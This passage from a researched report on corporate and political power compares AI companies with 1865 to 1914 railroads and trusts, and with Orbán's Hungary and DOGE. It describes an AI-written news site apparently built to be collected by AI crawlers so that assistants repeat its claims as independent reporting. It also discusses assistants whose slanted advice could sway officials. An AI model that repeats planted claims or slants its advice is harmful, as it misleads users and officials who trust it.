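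The site's code is better evidence than the detector. It contained a button for generating a story draft and a box for suggesting questions to an "AI interviewer". Publicly accessible records showed that the site's automated reviewer had marked 42 of the articles as needing revision, but the site published them all anyway. The site described itself as independent journalism. About 15% of its coverage concerned AI, and that coverage criticised Anthropic, state regulation and safety advocates.

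Who was behind the site is less certain. Johnston noticed that two of the only four X posts linking to it came from Patrick Hynes, who runs the public relations firm Novus. Novus lists the consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client, and Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded the super PAC network Leading the Future. Futurism's *Pressing Matter* calls the implications striking but "not a smoking gun".

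Leading the Future partly confirmed the connection. According to the newsletter Obsolete, the network said a vendor appeared to have used Acutus without the network's knowledge, and that it had ended the vendor's contract. This supports the claim that someone working for the network used Acutus, but not that the network ordered or knowingly paid for the articles.

OpenAI's involvement remains an allegation. The company says it has never funded or supported Leading the Future and that its president, Greg Brockman, donated personally. Obsolete reports that the director of the network's advocacy arm, Build American AI, called OpenAI a funder in a text message, which the company disputes. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites Acutus as a documented case of an AI company "apparently" funding such a site, which overstates the evidence.

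Acutus had almost no readers, and by August it had published nothing since Johnston exposed it, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026). But its operators may also have intended it for AI systems. Johnston found that they had set it up to encourage visits from the programs that collect web pages for AI models. An assistant searching for information about an AI bill might then repeat the site's claims as independent reporting, though nobody has shown that this happened.

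Disguised political messages don't require AI. *To persuade voters, campaigns and PACs make their own news brands* (Tharp, 2026) reports that the Senate Republicans' main super PAC and an affiliated group spent over $1.3 million in 90 days on Facebook advertisements from pages posing as news outlets. Democratic-aligned political groups use similar news brands. Build American AI also used human messengers. Obsolete reports that marketing agencies working for it offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a threat.

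### Advice to officials

A biased assistant could do more harm per user in government than among the public. A voter has one vote among millions and may change her mind back before the election, while an official may sign a document the same afternoon, and that decision stands even if the assistant's effect on his opinion soon fades. If a real mayor had $200 million to divide and reacted to Fisher and colleagues' conservative chatbot as the average Democrat did, he would give education about $11 million less.

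Officials already use AI assistants in policy work. The House of Representatives announced in September 2025 that it would give Microsoft's Copilot to thousands of staff, who brief members and draft bills. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Transportation Department planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. An assistant that drafts a regulation chooses which options to mention, which costs to count and which objections to answer. Officials who use it might not notice that an option was left out, even if they would reject a bad recommendation.

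The official who drafts a rule, the lawyer who checks it and the legislator's aide who reviews it may also all use the same AI model. Human advisers have different biases, so one may catch what another misses, but people who rely on one model could all miss the same thing. An agency could reduce this risk by having a different company's model, or a person working without AI, independently analyze important decisions.

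The evidence for these effects is still indirect, because the people who played mayors in Fisher and colleagues' study were members of the public with nothing at stake. Real officials know more about their subject, hear from lobbyists on several sides and have to defend their decisions. Federal agencies must normally publish proposed regulations for comment. These protections are weaker for a confidential briefing or a rushed decision.

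The government can set conditions for the models it buys, though it can't easily do so for those the public uses. An order Trump signed in July 2025 requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. An agency might be able to use the order against a vendor that slanted its model's advice. But the president's appointees interpret "neutral", so they could also use the order to make models favour the president's views.

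### Why control is harder than influence

The largest persuasive effects come from conditions that a company would struggle to reproduce. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to spend 14 minutes discussing one policy with a chatbot, and nobody argued the other side. Outside the study, voters ignore most political messages, and when they pay attention, the other side can respond, perhaps with equally persuasive AI. But many people now talk to chatbots every week without being paid, and researchers don't yet know whether repeated conversations would make the effects last.

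Competition among companies also limits each one's control over what people read. Someone who distrusts Grok can ask Claude or read a newspaper, and rivals have a commercial reason to publicise one another's biases. Competition helps less when the companies agree. OpenAI, Google and Meta might all prefer one national AI law to fifty state laws, and then asking another assistant might not provide a more independent view.

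By the 2026 midterms, most American voters expected AI to do more harm than good, even though hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots. This is good evidence that owning popular assistants doesn't by itself give companies control over what people think. It is weaker evidence that a deliberate campaign to sway opinion would fail, because there is no public sign that the leading companies had told their assistants to defend the industry.

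## Railroads and trusts in the United States, 1865 to 1914

After the American Civil War, the railroads and later the industrial combinations known as trusts became the largest businesses the country had ever had. They gained much of their political power lawfully, and governments often needed two or three decades to take it back.

### Land, passes and the Southern Pacific

Governments wanted railroads in places where private investors would not pay for them, so between 1850 and 1871 Congress offered railroad companies public land that they could sell or borrow against. The companies eventually received about 130 million acres, or roughly 7% of the land in the 48 contiguous states. The first transcontinental lines also got government loans of $16,000 to $48,000 per mile built, depending on the terrain.

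Congress granted this aid lawfully, but promoters corrupted some of its members to get more. The New Republic's *Capital Tracks*, a review of the historian Richard White's book *Railroaded*, describes how the promoters persuaded Congress to double the land subsidy by distributing bonds to "friends of influence". The Union Pacific's grant alone was as large as New Hampshire and New Jersey combined.

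The Union Pacific's leading shareholders then arranged to profit even if the railroad lost money. They controlled a construction company, Crédit Mobilier, and had the railroad pay it far more than the work cost. Estimates of the profit range from about $13 million to more than $40 million. Oakes Ames, a congressman and one of these shareholders, sold Crédit Mobilier shares to other members of Congress for much less than they were worth. A newspaper exposed the sales in 1872. The House censured Ames and one colleague, but no court convicted anyone.

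Free passes were a cheaper and usually lawful way to win goodwill. Railroads gave them to legislators, judges and newspaper editors. According to a complaint from August 1892, preserved by Georgia Historic Newspapers, companies also gave them "almost indiscriminately" to delegates at party conventions. An official who travelled on a pass every week had a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even though the pass didn't buy a particular vote. The federal railroad regulator pointed out, in a report quoted by The Arena in 1891, that carrying many people free pushed up the regular rates that other customers paid.

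In California, one group of owners came close to controlling the state's railroad policy. Leland Stanford was both governor and president of the Central Pacific railroad in 1862 and 1863. He and his partners later ran the Southern Pacific too, and owned most of the state's track. A new state constitution in 1879 created an elected commission to set rates, but the Southern Pacific dominated the commission for most of the next three decades. The company also withheld taxes it considered unfair. In 1886 it won a tax case against one county in the US Supreme Court, on a narrow point about how the state had valued the railroad's fences.

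As late as 1906, the Southern Pacific's chief lawyer, William Herrin, effectively chose the Republican candidate for governor, James Gillett. A San Francisco political boss later said that Herrin had paid him $14,000 to deliver his delegates at the party convention. Gillett won the election with 40% of the vote.

### Standard Oil

John D. Rockefeller founded Standard Oil in Ohio in 1870, when it had about 10% of American refining. By 1880 it had about 90%. It ran efficient refineries and bought out many competitors, but it also received secret rebates from railroads, which charged it the public rate and then refunded part of the money. Some discount made commercial sense, because large, regular shipments cost less to carry. A New York legislative committee that investigated in 1879 found rebates of up to 25% for favoured customers.

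A rebate could ruin an equally efficient competitor. Suppose two refiners each pay $1 a barrel for shipping and earn 20 cents in profit. If one of them gets a 25-cent rebate, it can cut its price by 20 cents and still make 25 cents a barrel. The other has to match the price and makes nothing.

In 1872 Rockefeller joined a scheme under which railroads would have paid him and his allies part of what their competitors spent on shipping. Pennsylvania cancelled its charter within months, before the scheme took effect. By then he had bought 22 of his 26 competitors in Cleveland, some of whom had sold because they expected the scheme to bankrupt them.

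State laws generally stopped a corporation from owning companies in other states. In 1882 the shareholders of about 40 Standard Oil companies got around this by handing their shares to nine trustees, who ran the companies as one business. Ohio's Supreme Court ruled in 1892 that Standard's Ohio company had no right to take part in the trust. But New Jersey had changed its law to let one corporation own others, so Standard was able to keep its structure by reorganising as a New Jersey holding company in 1899.

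Standard Oil also gave money to politicians. Its $250,000 contribution to William McKinley's 1896 presidential campaign was legal. Letters published in 1908 showed that the company had also paid Senator Joseph Foraker of Ohio tens of thousands of dollars, which he said were fees for legal work. Senators could lawfully do such work for private clients, so the line between a fee and a bribe was hard to enforce.

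| Act | Status at the time | What changed later |
|---|---|---|
| Federal land grants and loans | Lawful | Congress stopped making new land grants in 1871 |
| Giving members of Congress bonds or cheap shares for their help | Bribery, a federal crime since 1853 | Enforcement remained weak |
| Free passes for officials | Lawful in most places | California banned them for state officials in 1879, and Congress banned most interstate passes in 1906 |
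| Secret rebates | Legally uncertain and widely tolerated | Congress banned interstate rebates in 1887 and strengthened the ban in 1903 |
| Corporate gifts to federal campaigns | Lawful | Congress banned them in 1907 |
| Combining competitors in a trust | Largely untested | Federal law banned restraints of trade in 1890, and Ohio's court ruled against Standard in 1892 |

### State laws and the federal commission

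Farmers and merchants organised against the railroads and in the 1870s won laws that became known as Granger laws, after a farmers' association called the Grange. Maggor (2024), in *Escaping the Periphery*, explains that the commission Illinois created in 1871 became the template for Minnesota, Iowa, Wisconsin and other states. He argues that regulation shaped the railroads much more than historians have usually assumed.

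In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a state limit on what grain warehouses could charge. Chief Justice Morrison Waite reasoned that the public could regulate property "affected with a public interest", and he applied the same principle to railroads. But in the *Wabash* case of 1886, the Court ruled that states could not regulate journeys that crossed their borders, so only Congress could set rules for much of the country's rail traffic.

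Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act less than four months later. The act required "reasonable and just" rates, made railroads publish them and banned rebates. It also banned pooling, in which competing railroads agreed to share traffic or revenue, and restricted charging more for a short trip than for a longer one on the same line. It created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to enforce these rules, but did not expressly let the commission set rates.

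Judges then limited both state and federal regulators. In 1890 the Supreme Court held that courts could review whether state-set rates were reasonable. Oxford University Press' *Munn v. Illinois* (2013) says this practically overruled *Munn*. That seems too strong, because the Court upheld another state's limit on grain charges in 1892 and, according to Justia, explicitly adhered to *Munn*. States could still limit charges, but judges now made the final decision on whether those limits were reasonable.

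In May 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) had no power to set rates. In a statement printed that week in The Railroad Gazette, the commissioners asked Congress to give the ICC "the power in fact which it is supposed to have". Two years later Walter Clark, a justice of North Carolina's highest court, attacked what a newspaper headline called "usurpation" by federal judges in a speech to railroad commissioners from 34 states. By 1905 the Supreme Court had sided with the railroads in 15 of the 16 ICC cases it heard.

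### Olney's advice

In December 1892 Charles Perkins, president of the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy Railroad, was considering a campaign to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission. Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer, advised him against it in a letter that later became a standard example of regulatory capture. The New York Review of Books quotes it at length. Olney expected the campaign to fail, and thought that if Perkins attacked the commission as useless, Congress would probably give it the power it lacked. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, though the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and he expected it to adopt the railroads' point of view as it aged.

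In his letter to Perkins, Olney wrote that the courts had limited the ICC's functions. He didn't attribute its weakness to capture, though the letter is often read as proof that railroads controlled the commission. Perkins's wish to abolish it also suggests that at least one important railroad president didn't regard it as an ally.

Olney's career is better evidence of the industry's influence. He became US attorney general ten weeks later and reportedly kept a $10,000 retainer from Perkins's railroad, more than his government salary of $8,000. In 1894 he used court orders and federal troops against striking railroad workers. He was responsible for enforcing the Sherman Act of 1890, which banned business combinations that restrained trade, but wrote privately that he had chosen not to prosecute under a law he thought was no good.

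### How governments regained control

The Sherman Act was weak at first even when the government used it. In 1895 the Supreme Court refused to break up a company that had gained control of about 98% of American sugar refining, on the grounds that manufacturing was not interstate commerce. The Court was stricter with railroads, ruling in 1897 that the act covered their agreements on rates.

The government won its first major victory over a giant merger in 1904. In 1901, the financier J. P. Morgan and the railroad owners James J. Hill and E. H. Harriman had put competing northwestern railroads under a holding company, Northern Securities. President Theodore Roosevelt's administration sued, and the Supreme Court ordered the company dissolved by five votes to four.

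The Hepburn Act of 1906 finally let the ICC set maximum rates. Its orders took effect unless a court blocked them, so railroads no longer gained automatically from delay. The act also let the commission inspect railroads' accounts and require standard bookkeeping.

In California, reformers founded the Lincoln–Roosevelt League in 1907 to end the Southern Pacific railroad's control of politics. The League never had more than 100 members, but it helped win a law that replaced party conventions with primary elections, which were much harder for the company to manage. Hiram Johnson won the Republican primary for governor in 1910 by promising to kick the Southern Pacific out of politics, and then won the general election with 46% of the vote. In 1911 California strengthened its railroad commission and gave voters the power to propose laws, reject them and remove officials.

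Standard Oil lost its federal case in 1911. According to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Standard Oil v. United States* (2025), the government had filed about 12,000 pages on 40 years of the company's business dealings. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld a lower court's 1909 order to break up the company. But the Court also held, in *Standard Oil Company of New Jersey v. United States* (1911), that the Sherman Act banned only "unreasonable" restraints of trade, which gave later defendants more room to argue.

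| Power the companies held | First attempt to limit it | Effective limit | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting interstate rail rates | Interstate Commerce Act, 1887 | Hepburn Act, 1906 | 19 years |
| Standard Oil's combination | Sherman Act, 1890 | Breakup, 1911 | 21 years |
| The Southern Pacific's hold on California's regulator | State constitution, 1879 | Reforms of 1911 | 32 years |
| Northern Securities' merger | Federal lawsuit, 1902 | Dissolution, 1904 | 2 years |

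These delays do not include the years before anyone tried to act. Illinois had created its commission 35 years before the Hepburn Act, and Standard Oil had dominated refining for about a decade before Congress passed the Sherman Act. The Northern Securities case moved faster because the government already had a statute it could use and a president willing to enforce it. The merger was also new, so its owners had little time to entrench themselves.

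Competition also contributed to the reversal. Standard's share of refining had already fallen to about 65% by 1911, as competitors grew up around new oil fields in Texas and elsewhere. After the breakup, Standard's owners received shares in all 34 successor companies. Rockefeller lost central control of the industry, but he became richer as those shares rose, and his fortune could still buy influence.

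### Did the railroads want regulation?

In the 1960s the historian Gabriel Kolko challenged the usual account, in which farmers and merchants forced regulation on unwilling railroads. Harbeson's article *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916* (1967), named after Kolko's book, summarises his argument. Kolko argued that price wars kept ruining the railroads' profits, and that their private agreements collapsed because members secretly undercut one another. The railroads then turned to the federal government for the stability they couldn't create themselves, and became "the most important single advocates of federal regulation". In his account, they also preferred Congress to the states, whose rules they thought were harsher and more difficult to influence.

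Kolko conceded that the railroads had not deliberately started the movement and that no law could have passed without support from shippers, the businesses that sent goods by rail. The Interstate Commerce Act fits his theory poorly, because it banned the pools that many railroad managers wanted the government to enforce. Ten years later the Interstate Commerce Commission was still opposing a bill to legalise pools.

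Some of Kolko's evidence has also proved unreliable. Bradley and Donway, in *Gabriel Kolko's "Political Capitalism"*, checked several of his quotations against the originals. Kolko presented a remark by the steelmaker Andrew Carnegie in favour of government control as a response to price competition in steel, but Carnegie was writing about monopolies that could set their own prices. Kolko also cut a passage by Albert Fink, who managed the railroads' pools, so that a suggestion about what Congress might do if voluntary efforts failed read as a request for immediate action. On the next page of his testimony, Fink said that government should not interfere yet, and perhaps never should. Bradley and Donway favour free markets, but so did many of Kolko's admirers.

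The two sides also disagree about Charles Francis Adams Jr., who became president of the Union Pacific in 1884. The economist John Kay quotes him telling a congressman that he wanted "something having a good sound, but quite harmless". Bradley and Donway reply that Adams openly recommended a commission that could only investigate and publish, and accepted slightly more because he feared something extreme. Both accounts could be true. An executive who expects regulation anyway has reason to support the weakest version, so his support doesn't show that he would have preferred regulation to no regulation.

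Legal historian William Novak objects to the broader claim that reformers naively designed agencies for companies to capture. According to Philip Wallach, who reviewed the book containing the argument, Novak found that the conflict between public and private interests was central to the creation of these commissions. Novak (2023), in *American Antimonopoly and the Rise of Regulated Industries Law*, describes the regulation of railroads and utilities as part of the fight against monopoly. His account fairly describes what reformers intended, but it doesn't establish how well the agencies later resisted the companies.

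### Politically strong, badly run

Richard White gives a different reason to doubt that the railroads planned their own regulation: many of them could barely manage themselves. According to Reviews in History, he argues that incompetence and corruption plagued the transcontinental lines and that many failed financially. History News Network quotes his conclusion that such companies could be "internally chaotic, financially undisciplined, prone to failure" and still persist. Stanford and his partner Collis Huntington understood that a failing company could make its insiders rich. Adams tried to reform the Union Pacific, but the industry's political "friends" frustrated him.

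The companies' weakness helps explain their political activity. According to Stanford University's page on the book, the railroads' dependence on public largesse "drew them into the corridors of power". A company that could not survive without land, loans and lenient terms had to keep winning over legislators. A badly managed company can therefore still gain political influence, although poor management did limit what the railroads could do with theirs. Several of the largest railroads, including the Union Pacific, went bankrupt in the 1890s.

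### Similarities with AI companies

The closest parallel is the contest between state and federal rules. The railroads disliked strict state commissions, and many came to accept a federal regulator that at first had little power. AI companies that ask Congress to preempt state laws want something similar. But a weak federal regulator can become a strong one, as the ICC did after 19 years. The greater risk for the public is a law that cancels state rules and puts nothing effective in their place, as happened with interstate rates after the *Wabash* ruling until Congress acted.

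Public help for AI infrastructure is less like the land grants. The federal government has opened land to data centres and sped up permits, but private investors are paying for most of the construction. If AI companies came to need public guarantees or rescues, they would have the same reason as the railroads to stay close to politicians.

Offering a government agency chatbots for $1 is a little like giving officials free railroad passes, because both provide something valuable for almost nothing. But a pass benefited the official personally, while a cheap chatbot benefits the agency. The pass influenced officials through gratitude and habit, and an official could give it up by buying a ticket. An agency that has rebuilt its work around a chatbot would find it much harder to stop using it.

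The law on corporate campaign money has partly returned to what it was before 1907. Companies still can't give directly to federal candidates, but they can fund super PACs. Standard Oil couldn't legally repeat its gift to McKinley today, but it could give a larger amount to a super PAC supporting him.

### Limits of the comparison

The railroads had more power over many of their customers than AI companies have now. Many towns had only one line, and a farmer there had to pay its rates or leave his grain unsold. Most customers of an AI company can switch to a competitor, at least while several companies sell models of similar quality.

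But the railroads depended on people who could turn against them. Strikes in 1877 and 1894 stopped trains across much of the country, and the companies needed government troops to get them moving again. Shippers had money and organisations of their own. A group of independent oil producers, angry about rebates, persuaded a Pennsylvania congressman to introduce the first of the bills that led to the Interstate Commerce Act. Voters could still remove the railroads' allies, as they did in California once primaries let them choose the candidates. An AI company might need far fewer workers, and if it replaced enough workers elsewhere, its opponents would have less to bargain with.

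The railroads also never did the state's work. The Southern Pacific could help choose a governor, but it didn't draft his regulations, brief his advisers or analyse the evidence against it. The newly elected reformers who took over California's railroad commission in 1911 could do their work without the company's help. A reforming government that relied on an AI company for drafting and analysis would first have to replace the company's systems or find a way to check their output.

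Regulators could also see what they were regulating. Everyone who looked up a published rate saw the same figure, and after 1906 inspectors could compare it with the railroad's accounts. Investigators used records and witnesses to uncover even Standard Oil's secret rebates. An AI model's bias may leave no comparable record, especially if it appears only in private conversations.

Finally, the reformers could lose for decades and still succeed. A railroad that escaped regulation in 1890 was still much the same business in 1906, with its track in the same place. If an AI company's advantage grew within months, a 19-year delay between passing a law and enforcing it effectively could leave the government unable to resist the company.

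## Autocratic legalism and alliances between executives and firms

The railroads had to persuade legislatures to pass the laws they wanted, but an elected leader with a large enough majority can write his own. An AI company might therefore gain more from allying with such a leader than from lobbying a divided legislature. Together they could do a democracy great harm without breaking the law, though the company's insiders wouldn't necessarily end up in charge.

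### Removing limits by law

In autocratic legalism, an elected leader uses elections, statutes and courts to remove the limits on his own power. The political scientist Javier Corrales first applied the phrase to Hugo Chávez's Venezuela, where he saw Chávez use some laws, abuse others and leave inconvenient ones unenforced. Scheppele (2018), in *Autocratic Legalism*, puts more weight on the new laws such leaders make. Chávez, for example, called an assembly to write a new constitution and designed its election so that his party won 95% of the seats with 60% of the vote.

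Critics often struggle to object because each change resembles something a healthy democracy might do. Viktor Orbán in Hungary and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey both added judges to their constitutional courts while giving those courts many more cases to hear. The new judges could have been added to handle the larger caseload or to outvote the existing judges.

Two other terms largely overlap with Scheppele's "autocratic legalism". Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) describes "executive aggrandizement", in which elected executives use legal channels to weaken the checks on their power one by one. Unlike a coup, it is slow and leaves the same person in office. Scheppele's term also requires that the leader wants to monopolise power. Varol's *Stealth Authoritarianism* (2015) examines individual practices, such as suing a critical newspaper for libel or prosecuting an opponent under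 an ordinary criminal law. Varol argues that these practices also occur in countries with good democratic records, including the United States.

All three accounts are about people in public office. A company's chief executive can't pass a law or appoint a judge, so company insiders can take part only by allying with someone who can.

### Hungary after 2010

Hungary is Scheppele's main example. In 2010 Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its Christian Democratic partner won 68% of the seats in parliament with 53% of the vote. Parliament had one chamber and could amend the constitution with a single two-thirds vote, so Orbán could change any law without opposition votes.

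Fidesz replaced the constitution in 2011. It also gave many of its appointees unusually long terms so they would keep their posts if the party lost an election.

Fidesz took about three years to capture Hungary's constitutional court, expanding it from 11 judges to 15 and filling vacancies with its own choices. It also lowered the retirement age for judges on the ordinary courts from 70 to 62. The most senior judges usually ran those courts, so this opened up nearly half of the lower-court presidencies. The EU's highest court ruled in 2012 that the new age limit was unlawful discrimination, but by then other people held many of the posts.

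Fidesz then redrew the electoral districts and changed how votes turned into seats. In 2014 it kept its two-thirds majority with 45% of the vote.

Orbán's government dealt with the press mostly through money. It gave its advertising to friendly outlets and withheld it from critical ones, and businessmen close to Orbán bought many of those that struggled. In 2018 the businessmen handed most of their outlets to a foundation called KESMA, which the government exempted from competition review. KESMA controlled about 500 publications, according to Antena 3's *Construit să dureze la nesfârșit, desființat în câteva luni*.

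State contracts made these businessmen rich. Lőrinc Mészáros, a former gas fitter and childhood friend of Orbán's, became the wealthiest person in Hungary. Money.pl's *Oligarchowie Orbana chcą udobruchać nową władzę* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* finding that 14% of state tender money under Orbán went to 42 companies owned by 13 people with government connections. The arrangement could sustain itself because the contracts paid for friendly media, which helped Orbán win elections, and his victories brought more contracts.

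Some government contracting under Orbán may have been criminal. Hungary's anti-corruption authority examined about €10 billion of contracts from the last four years of his rule, especially for communications. It estimated that inflated prices accounted for around a third of the money, according to Timpul's *Oligarhii lui Orban, vizați într-o anchetă privind contracte de miliarde de euro*. But the main political steps followed the legal procedures of the time.

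### The 2026 election and its aftermath

On 12 April 2026 Orbán lost to Péter Magyar, a former member of the Fidesz establishment. Magyar's party, Tisza, won 53% of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats. Orbán conceded the same night. OSW's *Elections in Hungary* (2026) points out that the electoral system rewards the winning party, so the system that had helped Orbán gave Tisza enough seats to change the constitution.

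Magyar needed 133 seats for that. With a smaller majority, he would have faced a president and a constitutional court that Orbán's party had chosen, and they could have delayed his laws. As The Irish Times' *The dismantling of Viktor Orban's Hungary* (2026) explains, reformers in Poland soon reached a deadlock because a right-wing president could block their judicial reforms.

Magyar moved quickly, and in June parliament abolished a group of private foundations that had received public assets worth between €5 billion and €9 billion from Orbán's government, according to Fakti.bg's *Operation Purgatory against Orbans mafia system* (2026). In July it amended the constitution to end the president's term and make constitutional judges retire at 70, which removed the head of the court.

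Orbán's officials and business allies put up little resistance. Many civil servants were professionals who had never been loyal to Fidesz. Some backed Magyar before the election and others agreed to work for him afterwards, according to Європейська правда's *100 в’єтнамців проти Орбана* (2026). Several pro-Fidesz media companies closed once state advertising stopped. Gábor Polyák, a media analyst quoted in Infobae's *Peter Magyar acelera la reforma del Estado* (2026), said that the oligarchs wouldn't spend their own profits on these companies because nobody expected Orbán to return. Gyula Balásy, whose agencies had run the government's campaigns against migrants and the EU, offered several of his companies to the state. Newsbeast's *«Τρέμουν» οι πλούσιοι του Όρμπαν* reports that he is under investigation for financial crimes, which he denies committing.

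Punishing individuals has gone more slowly. By mid-November the authorities had arrested a former head of the central bank and found about €17.6 million in cash while investigating a former minister, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Ermittlungen gegen ehemaligen Minister* (2026). But Європейська правда judged that the accusations made public by 11 November came nowhere near proving that Orbán's leadership had committed crimes.

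Hungary shows that voters can reverse sixteen years of autocratic legalism, at least if officials count the votes honestly and the loser leaves office. Varol thought legal methods could prolong an autocracy by disguising it, but that they were also milder than open repression and sometimes left room for democracy to recover. Hungary also faced outside pressure that many countries don't, since the EU was withholding more than €16 billion.

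The repair is also risky, because Magyar has used some of Orbán's methods, including a retirement age that removes particular judges. The political analyst Daniel Hegedüs told The Irish Times that little constrains Magyar beyond public opinion, his popularity and perhaps the EU. Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, considers the removals dangerous but necessary. However, Magyar promised to keep the central bank governor appointed under Orbán and called the bank's independence "sacrosanct", according to The Irish Times' *Hungary’s new prime minister to remove president and other ‘Orbán puppets’* (2026).

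### What a leader and a technology firm can offer each other

Orbán's business allies were mostly builders, advertisers and media owners. A technology company can offer a leader more than they could, and it wants much the same in return.

| What changes hands | Who provides it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Firm | US agencies have bought phone location records from brokers without a warrant |
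| Surveillance | Firm | Hungary's interior ministry bought Pegasus, spyware that can take over a phone, and researchers found traces of it on journalists' phones |
| Propaganda | Firm | Balásy's agencies ran Orbán's campaigns |
| Administrative capacity | Firm | In 2025 Palantir won a $30 million contract for software that helps US officials choose whom to deport |
| Contracts | Leader | Balásy's companies went from no public contracts in 2012 to about 150 a year |
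| Protection | Leader | EU investigators found serious irregularities in street-lighting contracts won by a company that Orbán's son-in-law had part-owned, but Hungarian police closed the case |
| Favourable law | Leader | The exemption of KESMA from competition review |

These examples differ greatly in seriousness, and a government may buy software for good reasons. Such an exchange also doesn't need an explicit bargain. Bermeo notes that Turkish media outlets often belong to holding companies that depend on government contracts. During the Gezi Park protests of 2013, more than eighty journalists lost their jobs. The government may not have needed to threaten the owners, because they knew what it could do to their other businesses.

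Orbán had to assemble his system from many suppliers, including a spyware vendor, advertising agencies, hundreds of publications and a large civil service. One AI company might be able to provide most of this by itself. Its models could search intercepted messages, write propaganda tailored to each reader and process a ministry's paperwork. A leader would have fewer partners to manage but would depend more on each of them.

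### Replacing officials who might refuse

Officials sometimes refuse an order, even one that may be lawful. In January 2025 David Lebryk, the most senior career official at the US Treasury, retired after resisting requests for access to the federal payment system. The following month, at least seven federal prosecutors resigned rather than help drop corruption charges against Eric Adams, the mayor of New York. The Justice Department soon found others to sign the dismissal request, but the resignations had delayed it, and the public learned from the prosecutors' letters what was wrong with it.

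If an AI system prepared court papers or released payments, a leader would need only a few people to instruct it. The system might finish in an afternoon work that a reluctant department would have delayed for weeks, and no official's resignation would alert the press. The leader could also do things that now require too many willing people, such as checking the tax returns of every opposition donor.

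The system's developer could train it to refuse illegal orders, which might make it more dependable than a frightened official. This would help against a coup, but much less against autocratic legalism, because most of the orders would be legal. A model asked to draft Hungary's judicial retirement law would have found nothing in Hungarian law at the time that obviously forbade it. To refuse, it would need a standard beyond legality. Governments have reason to object if a private company sets that standard, and the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic over two limits of this kind.

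AI would also change whom the leader depends on. Orbán relied on thousands of officials, who could change sides when he lost. A leader who replaced them with AI would rely on whoever trains and maintains the system. If the government fully controlled the system, a new prime minister might find the system easier to take over than a hostile bureaucracy. If the system favoured the old leader or the company, winning an election might not be enough to take control of the state.

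### Who ends up in charge

Mikhail Khodorkovsky gained control of Yukos, a Russian oil company, when the government sold valuable businesses cheaply in the mid-1990s. The businessmen who benefited helped finance President Boris Yeltsin's re-election in 1996, and for a time some of them seemed more powerful than the government. By 2003 Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia. He funded opposition parties and raised official corruption with President Vladimir Putin at a televised meeting. Police arrested him that October, and he spent ten years in prison. Rosneft, a state oil company, took over Yukos's main oilfields and kept them running.

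Lajos Simicska was closer to his ruler, Orbán. He was a school friend who had managed Fidesz's finances, and he owned a construction company and several major news outlets. The two fell out in public in February 2015. Simicska's company then lost most of its state work, while Mészáros's businesses grew. Days after Orbán won the 2018 election, Simicska closed his newspaper, *Magyar Nemzet*, and a few months later he sold his remaining media companies. Orbán didn't need to jail him, because the state could give its work to other companies.

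South Africa's Gupta brothers came closer to controlling a government. They were in business with a son of Jacob Zuma, who was president from 2009 to 2018. Mcebisi Jonas, a deputy finance minister, testified that one of the brothers offered to make him finance minister and pay him 600 million rand if he cooperated. Jonas refused. A judicial commission concluded in 2022 that Zuma had helped the family gain influence over appointments and state companies, and that he would do almost anything they wanted. Zuma and the Guptas denied wrongdoing.

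This kind of control is known as state capture, and much of what the commission described was corrupt, so it wasn't lawful accumulation. It was also fragile, because it depended on a president who could be removed. South African banks closed the Gupta family's accounts in 2016, and the Guptas had already lost much of their protection when the governing party forced Zuma out in February 2018. They left the country and their business empire collapsed.

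In each case the businessman's wealth depended on assets or favours that the state could take away, and the state could function without him. Three cases can't establish a general rule, especially since these became famous because the alliances failed. A company that got what it wanted for decades without a quarrel would attract less attention.

### Musk and the Department of Government Efficiency

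Elon Musk spent more than $250 million helping Donald Trump win the 2024 election. On the first day of his second term, Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team inside the White House organisation rather than a true department, to cut spending and modernise federal technology. Musk directed its work as an unpaid temporary employee, although the White House told a court that he wasn't formally its administrator.

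DOGE's staff, some of whom came from Musk's companies, gained access to payment, personnel and Social Security records. They helped close most of the US foreign aid agency and push large numbers of officials out of government. Some of the agencies they cut regulated Musk's businesses. The White House said Musk would recuse himself from any conflicts of interest, but left it to him to identify them.

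The unelected team also tried using AI to make administrative judgements that experienced officials would normally make. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that a DOGE engineer had written software to pick out contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The software did this badly. It read only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract and sometimes overstated a contract's value by millions of dollars.

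DOGE was only partly an example of lawful influence. Several judges found parts of its work probably illegal, though the Supreme Court allowed it to see Social Security records for the time being. Its authority came from the president, and when officials resisted, Musk's team prevailed because Trump supported it.

Musk left at the end of May 2025 and within days was attacking Trump's main tax and spending bill. Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin decommissioning Dragon, the spacecraft that carries American astronauts to the International Space Station, but withdrew the threat within hours. Congress passed the bill in July, and it ended the tax credit for buyers of electric cars, which Musk's company Tesla sells. In November the director of the federal personnel office said DOGE no longer existed as a central organisation.

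Trump had won the political argument, but Musk's companies kept most of their government business. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in July that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that the Defense Department and NASA couldn't do without most of them. The same month, xAI won one of the Pentagon's four contracts for frontier AI. Musk later reconciled with Trump and spent heavily to support Republicans in the 2026 midterms.

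Musk was therefore harder to punish than Simicska. Courts and elections also gave him protection that Khodorkovsky couldn't rely on. However, the government most needed his rockets and satellites, while his AI models had several competitors.

### What democratic erosion says about insiders

If an AI company helped an elected leader dismantle a democracy by mostly lawful means, power could become concentrated in the leader's hands rather than those of the company's insiders. The insiders might become very rich and have a say over the rules for their own industry, while the leader decided everything else and could ruin any of them who objected.

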